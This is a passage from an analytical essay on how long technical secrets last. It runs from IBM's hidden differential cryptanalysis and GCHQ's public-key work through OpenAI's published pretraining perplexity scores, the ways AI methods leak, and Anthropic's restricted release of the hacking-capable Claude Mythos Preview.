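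Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) why IBM had kept the attack secret. The attack worked against many ciphers, and after discussions with the NSA the team concluded that publishing the reasons for its design would reveal the attack and make the United States lose an advantage over other countries. IBM published the full cipher without those reasons, and many people suspected that it was hiding a trap door. The unexplained design choices actually made the cipher stronger against the attack.

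Outsiders found differential cryptanalysis between 1988 and 1990. Bert den Boer used some of its ideas in 1988 to break the four-round version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir had been studying the general method since 1988 and set it out in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). Sean Murphy published it independently, also in 1990. IBM had kept its lead for about fourteen years, or sixteen counting to the full publication.

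This time publication did cause a jump in what outsiders could do. In 1985, one well-known approach could at best make the search for a six-round DES key four times faster, and its inventors had proved that it could not work against eight or more rounds. Biham and Shamir could break the eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack also worked on several newer ciphers, whose designers did not have the warning that IBM could have given in 1974. To use it against the full DES, however, an attacker had to choose over a hundred trillion messages and get the target's own machine to encrypt them, which Coppersmith called infeasible. Banks using DES were safe because its designers had built it to resist this kind of attack, which the banks did not know about.

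GCHQ's public-key method would have become more useful if more people had adopted it, so secrecy wasted much of its value. The agencies had a much better reason to keep differential cryptanalysis secret, because an attack loses value when others learn of it.

### How long should a secret last?

A simple model of rediscovery starts with *n* outside teams. Each finds the method at an average rate of *r* times a year. If they work independently and the rate never changes, then

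expected life of the secret = 1/(*n* × *r*),

and the chance that it survives for *t* years is *e*^(−*nrt*). The table takes *r* as 0.05, so that a single team would need twenty years on average.

| Outside teams | Expected life | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 years | 78% | 50% |
| 2 | 10 years | 61% | 25% |
| 5 | 4 years | 29% | 3% |
| 40 | 6 months | under 0.01% | practically nil |

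The general idea of public keys stayed secret for a little over five years. Hellman's recollections suggest there were two outside teams, Merkle on his own and Diffie with Hellman. The model predicts ten years for two teams, but five teams would fit about as well. A single case cannot distinguish between these counts, because if a secret lasts 5.3 years, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected life runs from about a year and a half to more than two centuries. The count of teams is also unreliable, because people remember Merkle and Diffie for having succeeded. Anyone who tried and failed should also count towards *n*, which would lower *r*.

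Differential cryptanalysis fits worse. Many attempted attacks on DES were published after 1977, so five teams is probably too few, yet even with five the secret would have had only a 3 per cent chance of lasting fourteen years. The fit could be improved by assuming a lower *r* for a harder problem. With five teams, *r* would have to be about 0.014 to give an expected life of fourteen years.

That doesn't explain why den Boer, Murphy, and Biham and Shamir all reached their results within about two years of each other. The cipher FEAL probably does. Biham and Shamir (1993) write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that FEAL prompted the first version of their attack. It was a weaker cipher that gave several people somewhere to start, so their rates of discovery rose together. Merkle and Diffie also started within a year of each other, when computer networks were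 making the key-distribution problem matter to civilians. If rediscoveries cluster like this, the fact that a secret has lasted ten years is little help in predicting whether it will last an eleventh.

The rate also depends on what the searchers know. GCHQ's specialists had Ellis's proof and still needed almost four years, until someone arrived who knew the right mathematics. At MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman took roughly half a year after reading Diffie and Hellman, which would be a rate of about 2 a year, forty times the figure in the table. This is again a single success, and other readers may have failed. But it suggests that publishing a well-defined problem, with good reasons to think it has a solution, can shorten the time a method stays secret far more than adding a few teams would.

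The model also leaves out leaks, which would add a term to the rate and probably matter a good deal for AI methods, since staff move between companies. It assumes, too, that whoever rediscovers a method publishes it. If only a fraction *p* of finders publish, a rival has the method after 1/(*nr*) years on average, but the public waits 1/(*nrp*). With five teams and one finder in four publishing, the first rival waits an average of four years and the public sixteen. The NSA may be an example of a finder that did not publish. Its director claimed that the agency had discovered public-key cryptography a decade before the academics, though Diffie notes that nobody offered any public evidence.

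### The secrets missing from the record

Historians can measure how long a secret lasted only if they learn that it existed, and agencies decide when that happens. Ellis wrote that agencies normally release such work only after secrecy clearly has no further benefit. That is often after outsiders have found the same thing. Secrets that nobody has rediscovered or declassified are missing from the record, so the known cases tend to understate how long secrets last.

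The effect can be large. If secrets last twenty years on average and come out at the model's constant rate, about 71 out of a hundred will have come out after twenty-five years, and those 71 will have lasted ten years on average. A historian who looked only at those would conclude that secrets last half as long as they really do.

Even after outsiders rediscover a secret method, the original discovery stays unknown unless its owner discloses it. GCHQ planned to publish in 1984 but dropped the idea during the uproar over *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a retired British intelligence officer. It released the papers in 1997, partly because Cocks was about to give a talk on related work and expected awkward questions. Without that disclosure, public-key cryptography would look like an American invention with no secret history.

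Very short secrets also go missing, which creates some bias the other way. If a company finds a useful trick and a rival publishes it three months later, the company has little reason to tell anyone it was first. For governments, the missing long secrets probably matter more. Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that his team had known of their attack since 1974. When they asked whether it was the strongest attack on DES the team had known, he refused to answer, though he repeated that he thought the cipher was still viable.

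## OpenAI's private record of its training progress, published in November 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published scores for the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The scores describe each model before OpenAI turns it into a product. AI companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI released this part of its records while competitors could still use it, whereas GCHQ released its papers on public-key cryptography when outsiders had almost nothing left to learn from them.

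Pachocki accepted that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood. He published them because he wants the leading developers to agree not to pass certain scores until they can monitor AI systems better. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, he did not propose a first limit or a date.

### Predicting the next token

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which it processes an enormous amount of text and computer code and repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the right token a little more probable. This produces a base model, which developers then post-train to follow instructions or reason at length before answering. Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because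 a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space.

To test a base model, developers use text that they kept out of its training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

L = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*, with *n* = *N*.

A lower score is better, and a model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would score 0. *e*^(−L) is the typical probability, or more exactly the geometric mean, that the model gave to the right token. A single low probability reduces it sharply. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 once and 0.1 once, its typical probability is 0.3, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

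This assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual for this quantity, which is also called cross-entropy loss. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) offers a check, because it showed the model's loss on company code as a little over 1 bit per word. Pachocki's figure for GPT-4 is 0.91. If his figure is in natural units, it equals 1.31 bits, which fits the report, whereas 0.91 bits would be too low. The check is rough because OpenAI may have changed the test since then.

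The scores and abilities below come from Pachocki's essay and the summary in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities follow from the formula.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 0.37 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 0.40 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
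| below 0.80 | above 0.45 | new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 0.47 | answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | 0.50 to 0.51 | unknown |

The rise from 0.40 to 0.47 compounds with each token in a passage. The model at 0.76 gives a typical line of twenty tokens about 20 times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. Over a hundred tokens, the ratio is more than three million.

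None of this shows which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known this in advance, and he expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68. He says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

### Three flat years and a steep one

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The score, where lower is better, then fell a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had just released, and an internal model scored lower still. The chart shows outsiders a hidden gap between OpenAI's public and internal models, though on only one measure.

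On Mowshowitz's reading, GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026. OpenAI could apparently have paid for a bigger, better base model during the years when scores were flat, so some of the flatness reflects which models it chose to sell.

OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation, although AI helped design its latest models. If so, most of the improvement was expensive and doesn't count as slack. But Pachocki thinks that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI systems could find a great many of them "as soon as 2027". If he is right, a good deal of slack remains in one of the most competitive areas of AI because nobody has noticed it yet. He knows more about the subject than almost any outsider, but this is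 a forecast, and it also supports the limits he is proposing.

### What outsiders had worked out

Outsiders already knew that OpenAI relied on this measure. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes staff who preferred loss and perplexity to benchmarks. But outsiders could not calculate the scores because they had neither the base models nor OpenAI's code. They could test finished products, which combine the effects of pretraining and post-training.

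That allowed a long argument about whether pretraining had stopped producing better models. In 2024 several news organisations reported that progress at the leading companies was slowing, while many researchers insisted that it was not. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's chart because it was information from a closed laboratory that at last supported the researchers. Both sides seem to have been partly right, since the base models in OpenAI's main products hardly improved for most of the period and then improved quickly.

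Outsiders can sometimes discover which earlier model a closed model was built on. In research republished in HackerNoon's *Secret Tokens, Secret Trouble*, investigators asked models to repeat strange strings of characters. A model often fails if the string is in its vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in its training text. Mistral, a French AI company, had not said how its Medium model divided up text, but the model failed on strings that typically defeat models built on Meta's Llama 2, which matched what people had learned from a leaked copy. Such tests reveal little about how good a model's pretraining was.

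Microsoft had much better information. It is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, sells OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers and also builds competing ones. On 15 October 2026, five weeks before the public saw any scores, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that a new Microsoft base model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. He said Microsoft had compared the models privately, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Business Insider.

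After Pachocki's essay appeared, Microsoft got permission to publish its result on OpenAI's test. Microsoft's model scored 0.819, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* describes as close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. That is a weaker claim than "better", though Microsoft may have used other tests in October. If the figure of a quarter is right, OpenAI's training still had a lot of room to become more efficient, at least by the standards of a company that started later and could learn from it.

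### Doubts about the curve

OpenAI tested the models on a fixed snapshot of its own code, and it admits that the sample is small. Using the same tokens for every model reduces the effect of the small sample on their ranking, because an unusually hard passage affects all of them. A larger concern is that the company's code may not represent other material. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-3. If newer models train on a larger share of code, their scores on this test could improve faster than their general ability.

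The score also depends on how the model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, works. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, and GPT-4o and its successors used another. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Suppose a file contains 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model scores 0.91 per token, a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but scores 0.96 per token. An uncorrected change in this direction would hide some real progress after GPT-4. It would not explain the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

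Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about trends in AI, suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. The dates could have this effect because, according to Raschka's caption, the chart places models by date of release or evaluation. If OpenAI finished GPT-6.2 four months before releasing it, but plotted it by release date and the internal model by test date, the two points would be four months too close together and the line between them too steep. Mixing the two kinds of date also prevents the chart from showing each model's release delay, which dated internal scores could have revealed.

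Nobody knows the lowest possible score either. Programmers make arbitrary choices, so no model could predict their code perfectly. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki's warning that as models approach the minimum, smaller gains in the score will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence.

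The most serious limitation is that the score leaves out everything after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its log-perplexity. Mowshowitz observes that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the new reasoning models, so someone who had seen only the chart would have missed it. A low score doesn't guarantee a good product either. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely intelligent but bad at working out what its users want, and most of the early feedback was negative.

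People had already argued about how much GPT-3's perplexity mattered. In the online exchange *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant was not very impressed by the model because they estimated that ordinary progress would have reached its perplexity in another year or two. Another replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on a standard collection of text.

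Comparing companies is even harder because each trains on different data and divides text differently. Suleyman, who supports publishing the companies' scores, says they are not directly comparable.

### How AI methods became secret

OpenAI's essay reported the results of its training but almost nothing about the methods. A few years earlier, leading laboratories routinely published both. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, but it explained how the model worked. Its GPT-3 paper (2020) gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the mixture of text used to train it.

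In 2022, DeepMind showed how valuable such openness could be. Its researchers found that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model using about the same computing power for training. This was almost pure slack, since any developer could get a better model for the same money by training a smaller one on more text. Because DeepMind published the result, everyone could use it.

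OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. The company cited competition and safety. The same year, the *Washington Post* reported that Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, had told researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Researchers there also had to convince several colleagues before publishing.

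At a pace of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's capabilities index, six months of progress amounts to 7.5 points. This shows why a commercial laboratory might want the delay, though it doesn't measure the value of any one paper.

### Why a laboratory can't easily sell a trick

A company with a secret method would find it difficult to license it to competitors, for a reason Kenneth Arrow explained in a 1962 essay on the economics of invention. Buyers can't tell what information is worth without knowing it, but once the seller has revealed it, they have no need to pay.

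Suppose a laboratory finds a change to its training procedure that cuts computing costs by 30 per cent. It can show a rival two loss curves, one with the change and one without, but the rival can't tell from them whether it would get the same saving on its own data and machines. It can't test that until the laboratory explains the change. A confidentiality agreement helps only a little, because the rival may already be working on something similar and won't want to risk a lawsuit by seeing the laboratory's method. A patent protects some inventions during a sale, but the laboratory would have to publish the method and would find it hard to detect others using it in their own data centres.

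Laboratories therefore tend to sell access to the finished model. They can also form a long partnership in which the buyer pays for everything the seller will discover, so nobody has to price each idea separately. Microsoft has had such an arrangement with OpenAI. Under terms the companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, whichever came first.

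Without a market for individual methods, there is no price to show outsiders that a valuable one exists. The method also isn't licensed to the companies that could make the most of it. Other companies have to rediscover it or get it without paying.

### How secrets get out

The simplest way to get a method is to hire someone who knows it. California, where many of the largest AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids departing employees to take files, but they remember which experiments worked and which failed, and knowing the failures can save a new employer months of work. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #169* that Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined Anthropic in 2026 to work on using AI to improve AI. Nothing suggests that he took any secrets, but after enough such moves each laboratory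 employs people with a good idea of how the others work. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, claiming that he had copied confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

Published papers also reveal methods, including some that the author's competitors are trying to hide. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and hid the full text of its reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and a paper explaining how it had trained R1 to reason using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. OpenAI's release had shown rivals that the approach worked, which may have shortened the search considerably, as with public-key cryptography.

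The secret looks older if one counts from OpenAI's internal work. In November 2023, fourteen months before R1, Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which it later identified as the forerunner of the reasoning models. The early project may have been far from a usable method, so OpenAI's real lead was probably longer than four months but shorter than fourteen.

A competitor can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's model many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them, so a competitor can catch up in what its model can do but may get no better at pretraining.

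Theft can reveal the methods themselves. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The public learned of it only when the *New York Times* reported it in July 2024. In January 2026 a California jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while building businesses in China. Leaks can also be accidental. The leaked Mistral model came from an employee of one of the company's customers. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #162* that the full source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, became public in 2026. Rivals can learn from that code how Anthropic connects its model to a programmer's computer, but not how it trained the model.

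### The four-month lag

The combined effect shows in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that the best of them trail the best closed models by about four months. In late 2024 it put the lag at about a year, though it measured the lag differently. Many developers of open-weight models have less money and fewer advanced chips than OpenAI or Google, so a lag this short suggests that secret methods don't keep released models far ahead for long. It doesn't prove that the methods have spread, because a developer can reach the same benchmark score with a different method, more computing power or distillation. A secret that only makes training cheaper might not affect the score.

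Epoch can measure the lag only from the day outsiders can test the closed model. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The measured lag is four months, but the company had the capability eight months before the open model did. If the company has kept improving at the usual 15 points a year, its best private model in September is 10 points ahead of open models, rather than the 5 points implied by the measured lag. A longer release delay would widen the real gap without changing the measured lag, as long as open-weight developers still needed four months after the release.

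They might also need longer than four months to match a model that the company never released, because nobody outside could distil it, study its answers or be sure that what it does is possible. The lead would still end eventually, since staff change jobs and other laboratories run their own experiments, but we can't tell from Epoch's figure how long it would last.

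## Claude Mythos Preview: a capability measured and announced but not released

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model yet, and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, so Anthropic offered it to about 50 organisations that could use it to fix flaws in important systems. Most competitors could not query the model, study it or train on its answers, but OpenAI was selling a model with similar hacking ability by the end of the month.

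### Fifteen weeks from first use to release

Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. Before doing so, the company set aside 24 hours to check whether the model might damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before.

In late March Anthropic accidentally exposed a draft announcement in an unsecured data store, and Fortune reported its contents. Awesome Capital's *AI Disruption Back* (2026), a blog post that quotes the Fortune story, says Anthropic confirmed that customers with early access were already trying the model. Anthropic then officially announced the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the restricted programme. The announcement listed eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security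 companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and mentioned over 40 other organisations. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first wide internal use | Days until Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version | 0 | 105 |
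| 27 March | Shares fall after the report of the leak | 31 | 74 |
| 7 April | System card and restricted release | 42 | 63 |
| 30 April | UK test results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 65 | 40 |
| 2 June | Anthropic invites about 150 more organisations | 98 | 7 |
| 9 June | General release of Fable 5 | 105 | 0 |

The release delay was therefore 105 days, or slightly more if counted from when Anthropic noticed signs of strong abilities during training. The public did not know the model existed for the first 31 days, and had its scores but no access to it for the last 63.

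The 105-day delay was not long. At 15 ECI points a year, it amounts to about 4.3 points of progress. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, and few people thought OpenAI was withholding it. Anthropic's delay was unusual mainly because the company announced the model partway through.

Fable 5 ended the delay for only some abilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it is identical to Mythos 5, an updated version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic offers to vetted partners, except for limits on what it will do. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead when a user asks about hacking or sensitive biology. Ordinary customers therefore got help with programming after 105 days but still had no access to the hacking skills. On 6 October, more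 than seven months after first internal use, Anthropic opened three tiers of access to the hacking skills for qualified security professionals. A US export-control order had also made Anthropic suspend both new models for almost three weeks in June.

### Two baselines for the jump

Anthropic described the scores as a striking leap over Opus 4.6, its best public model when it first used Mythos Preview. Other public models were better than Opus 4.6 at some things, however. The table below uses the percentages Anthropic published, and the best rival score in each row comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

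| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best public rival | Lead over Opus 4.6 | Lead over rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (repairing real software) | 77.8 | 53.4 | 57.7 | 24.4 | 20.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 56.8 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 82.0 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 79.6 | 72.7 | 75.0 | 6.9 | 4.6 |
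| USAMO 2026 (olympiad proofs) | 97.6 | 42.3 | 95.2 | 55.3 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

Nearly all of the 55-point jump in olympiad mathematics was Anthropic catching up with OpenAI, since anyone could already get such proofs from GPT-5.4 in April. In software repair, none of the public models listed came close to Mythos Preview, so there was a hidden gap whether the comparison is with Anthropic's previous model or the best public one.

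The olympiad marks need some care because the three AI models that graded the proofs included Mythos Preview itself and Opus 4.6. Favouritism probably made little difference, since each proof got the lowest of the three marks and Gemini, the only grader from another company, found no problems in 58 of the 60 solutions. The limit on the maximum score matters more, because a model that starts from 95.2 can gain at most 4.8 points, and Mythos Preview gained half of them.

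Time limits can also make a lead look smaller. When Anthropic reran Terminal-Bench with corrected tasks and roughly four times as much time for each, Mythos Preview scored 92.1 and GPT-5.4 scored 75.3, which widened the lead from 6.9 points to 16.8.

To get away from single tests, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, largely from internal benchmarks. It drew one straight line through its best models' scores up to a chosen date and another through those after it, then calculated

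slope ratio = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it.

A ratio of 1 would mean no change of pace. Anthropic got between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it used as the breakpoint. Each trend line is based on only a few models, and few benchmarks are hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. The pace did seem to have increased, but the range is too wide to establish by how much.

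In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, disagreed that anything dramatic had happened. He was responding to alarm over a chart by METR, a research group that measures the length of the software tasks AI models can complete. The chart covers only software, and its headline figure requires success only half the time. Marcus wrote that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a broader measure, citing a graph by the writer Ramez Naam.

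Both findings can be true, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own earlier models, whereas the public ECI includes every major developer. A company that had been behind in mathematics could rise far above its own trend while raising the industry's best score only a little. An index that averages many subjects will also dilute an unusually large gain in one of them, and the gain that worried Anthropic was in hacking.

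Anthropic said that human researchers were responsible for the gains it could identify. It kept the details of their advance secret, though it gave some outside reviewers more information. Outsiders therefore learned that a better method existed and roughly how much it might be worth, which is more than they usually learn about private slack.

### What outsiders could check

By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

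Anthropic could not describe most of the flaws until someone had fixed them. For many of these it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the full description. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the text has not changed since April. A company can use the same method to prove later that it had a secret result by a certain date. The hash does not prove that an AI found the flaw without help.

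R&D World reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the industry, pointed out two omissions. Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with conventional programs that search code for flaws, and it had not said how often the model raised false alarms. Without those figures, outsiders could not tell how much of the work was new.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provided better evidence by testing the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no defenders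 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

### OpenAI's model a few weeks later

AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. The model finished the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It scored 71.4 per cent on the institute's hardest set of shorter tasks, slightly above Mythos Preview's 68.6 and far above GPT-5.4's 52.4, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

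Anthropic had estimated that a competitor would need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar hacking skills. It could test every public model, but presumably not OpenAI's unreleased ones. Still, it should have allowed for the public hints about what OpenAI had. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, responded to the announcement by saying that GPT-5.4 already had a strong reputation for finding flaws and that OpenAI had stronger models coming. OpenAI's president had talked about the next one, code-named Spud, on a podcast.

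GPT-5.5 could have matched Claude Mythos without OpenAI learning of Anthropic's secret advance or rediscovering it. OpenAI must have started work on GPT-5.5 well before April. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking skill increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. Two companies could therefore reach the same skill at about the same time by different methods, even if both kept their methods secret.

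Anthropic kept developing the model while withholding it. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5's total was now 3 of 10. That difference could easily be luck. If two equally good models had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, the split would be at least this uneven about 37 per cent of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had finished.

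In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both performed well above that trend. Capability on this measure seems to have jumped, though AISI could not tell whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The cause is more likely something both companies had done than secrecy, because the jump appeared in both companies' models within weeks and one of those models was on sale. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* puts both models in a new class of larger models.

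By the end of April, Anthropic's restrictions no longer kept this level of skill within one company. They still served a purpose because OpenAI put strict limits on the public version of GPT-5.5 and reserved the freer version for vetted defenders. But a third company could defeat both sets of restrictions by releasing a comparable model without limits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

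### How investors reacted

Anthropic had no listed shares, so investors who believed the news could trade only in other companies, and they sold shares in cybersecurity firms. They had done the same in February, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a much more modest tool that looks for flaws in code and suggests repairs.

| Company | 23 February, after Claude Code Security | 27 March, after the leak | 9 April, after the announcement |
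|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | nearly −10% | about −6% | −7.5% |
| Zscaler | nearly −10% | about −6% | −11.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | −3% | about −6% | −3.9% |

The February figures come from B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026), the March figures from Nath's *Cybersecurity stocks fall up to 6% on Claude Mythos poses major risks* (2026), and the April figures from CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

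On 27 March the reaction was fast and at first even larger. Shortly after trading began, Zscaler was down more than 9.5 per cent and Tenable, another security firm, more than 13 per cent, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI "Backfiring" on Cybersecurity* (2026). By 15:15 GMT, less than two hours after the opening, they were down 5.6 and 8.3 per cent (ShareCompare, 2026). A fund that holds shares across the sector finished 4.5 per cent lower.

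Not all of this was due to Mythos. The S&P 500 index of large American companies also fell by about 1 per cent that day (ThreatCluster, *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*). If the fund normally moves in step with the market, that leaves 3.5 points of its fall for the leak to explain, and fewer if it normally swings more. The broker XTB connected the fall with Claude Code Security as well (*Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off*, 2026). In April, software shares in general were falling, and analysts had just published mixed views on whether AI would help or hurt Zscaler. The February figures have the same problem, because Palo Alto had reported disappointing results the week before (Stocktwits, *CRWD, PANW, ZS, Other Cybersecurity Stocks Fall Hard On New AI Scare*).

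How far share prices fell had little to do with what the models could do. CrowdStrike's shares fell more over a code scanner than over the most capable hacking model anyone had measured, and they fell in April even though the company was one of Anthropic's partners. It was also unclear whether security firms would suffer. The investment bank Stephens argued that models like Mythos might create more threats rather than reduce the need for protection (Kumaresan, 2026, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*). Another bank, Berenberg, thought the functions were not new in principle. Alchian's investors only had to work out who sold lithium, while these investors also had to guess whether the news was good or bad for the companies whose shares they were selling.

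The timing fits the semi-strong form of market efficiency, in which prices reflect only public information. Anthropic's staff had been using the model for a month before the leak, and some outsiders had access too, but the clear reaction came after Fortune published its story. This doesn't rule out informed trading in that month. People at the early customers knew something that might move other companies' shares, and a small amount of selling would be hard to notice. Struby's method could test for such trading, but the February sell-off ended the day before Anthropic's staff got the model, so it is hard to choose a normal period for comparison.

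### Why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic said it withheld the model for safety reasons. Its written safety policy did not require this, so it could reverse the decision at any time. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, finds the reason convincing, because anyone with a credit card could otherwise have obtained working attacks on nearly all the world's software. If safety was the main motive, one would expect Anthropic to hold the model back until it could block such attacks, and to restrict the hacking skills for longer than the rest, which is roughly what it did.

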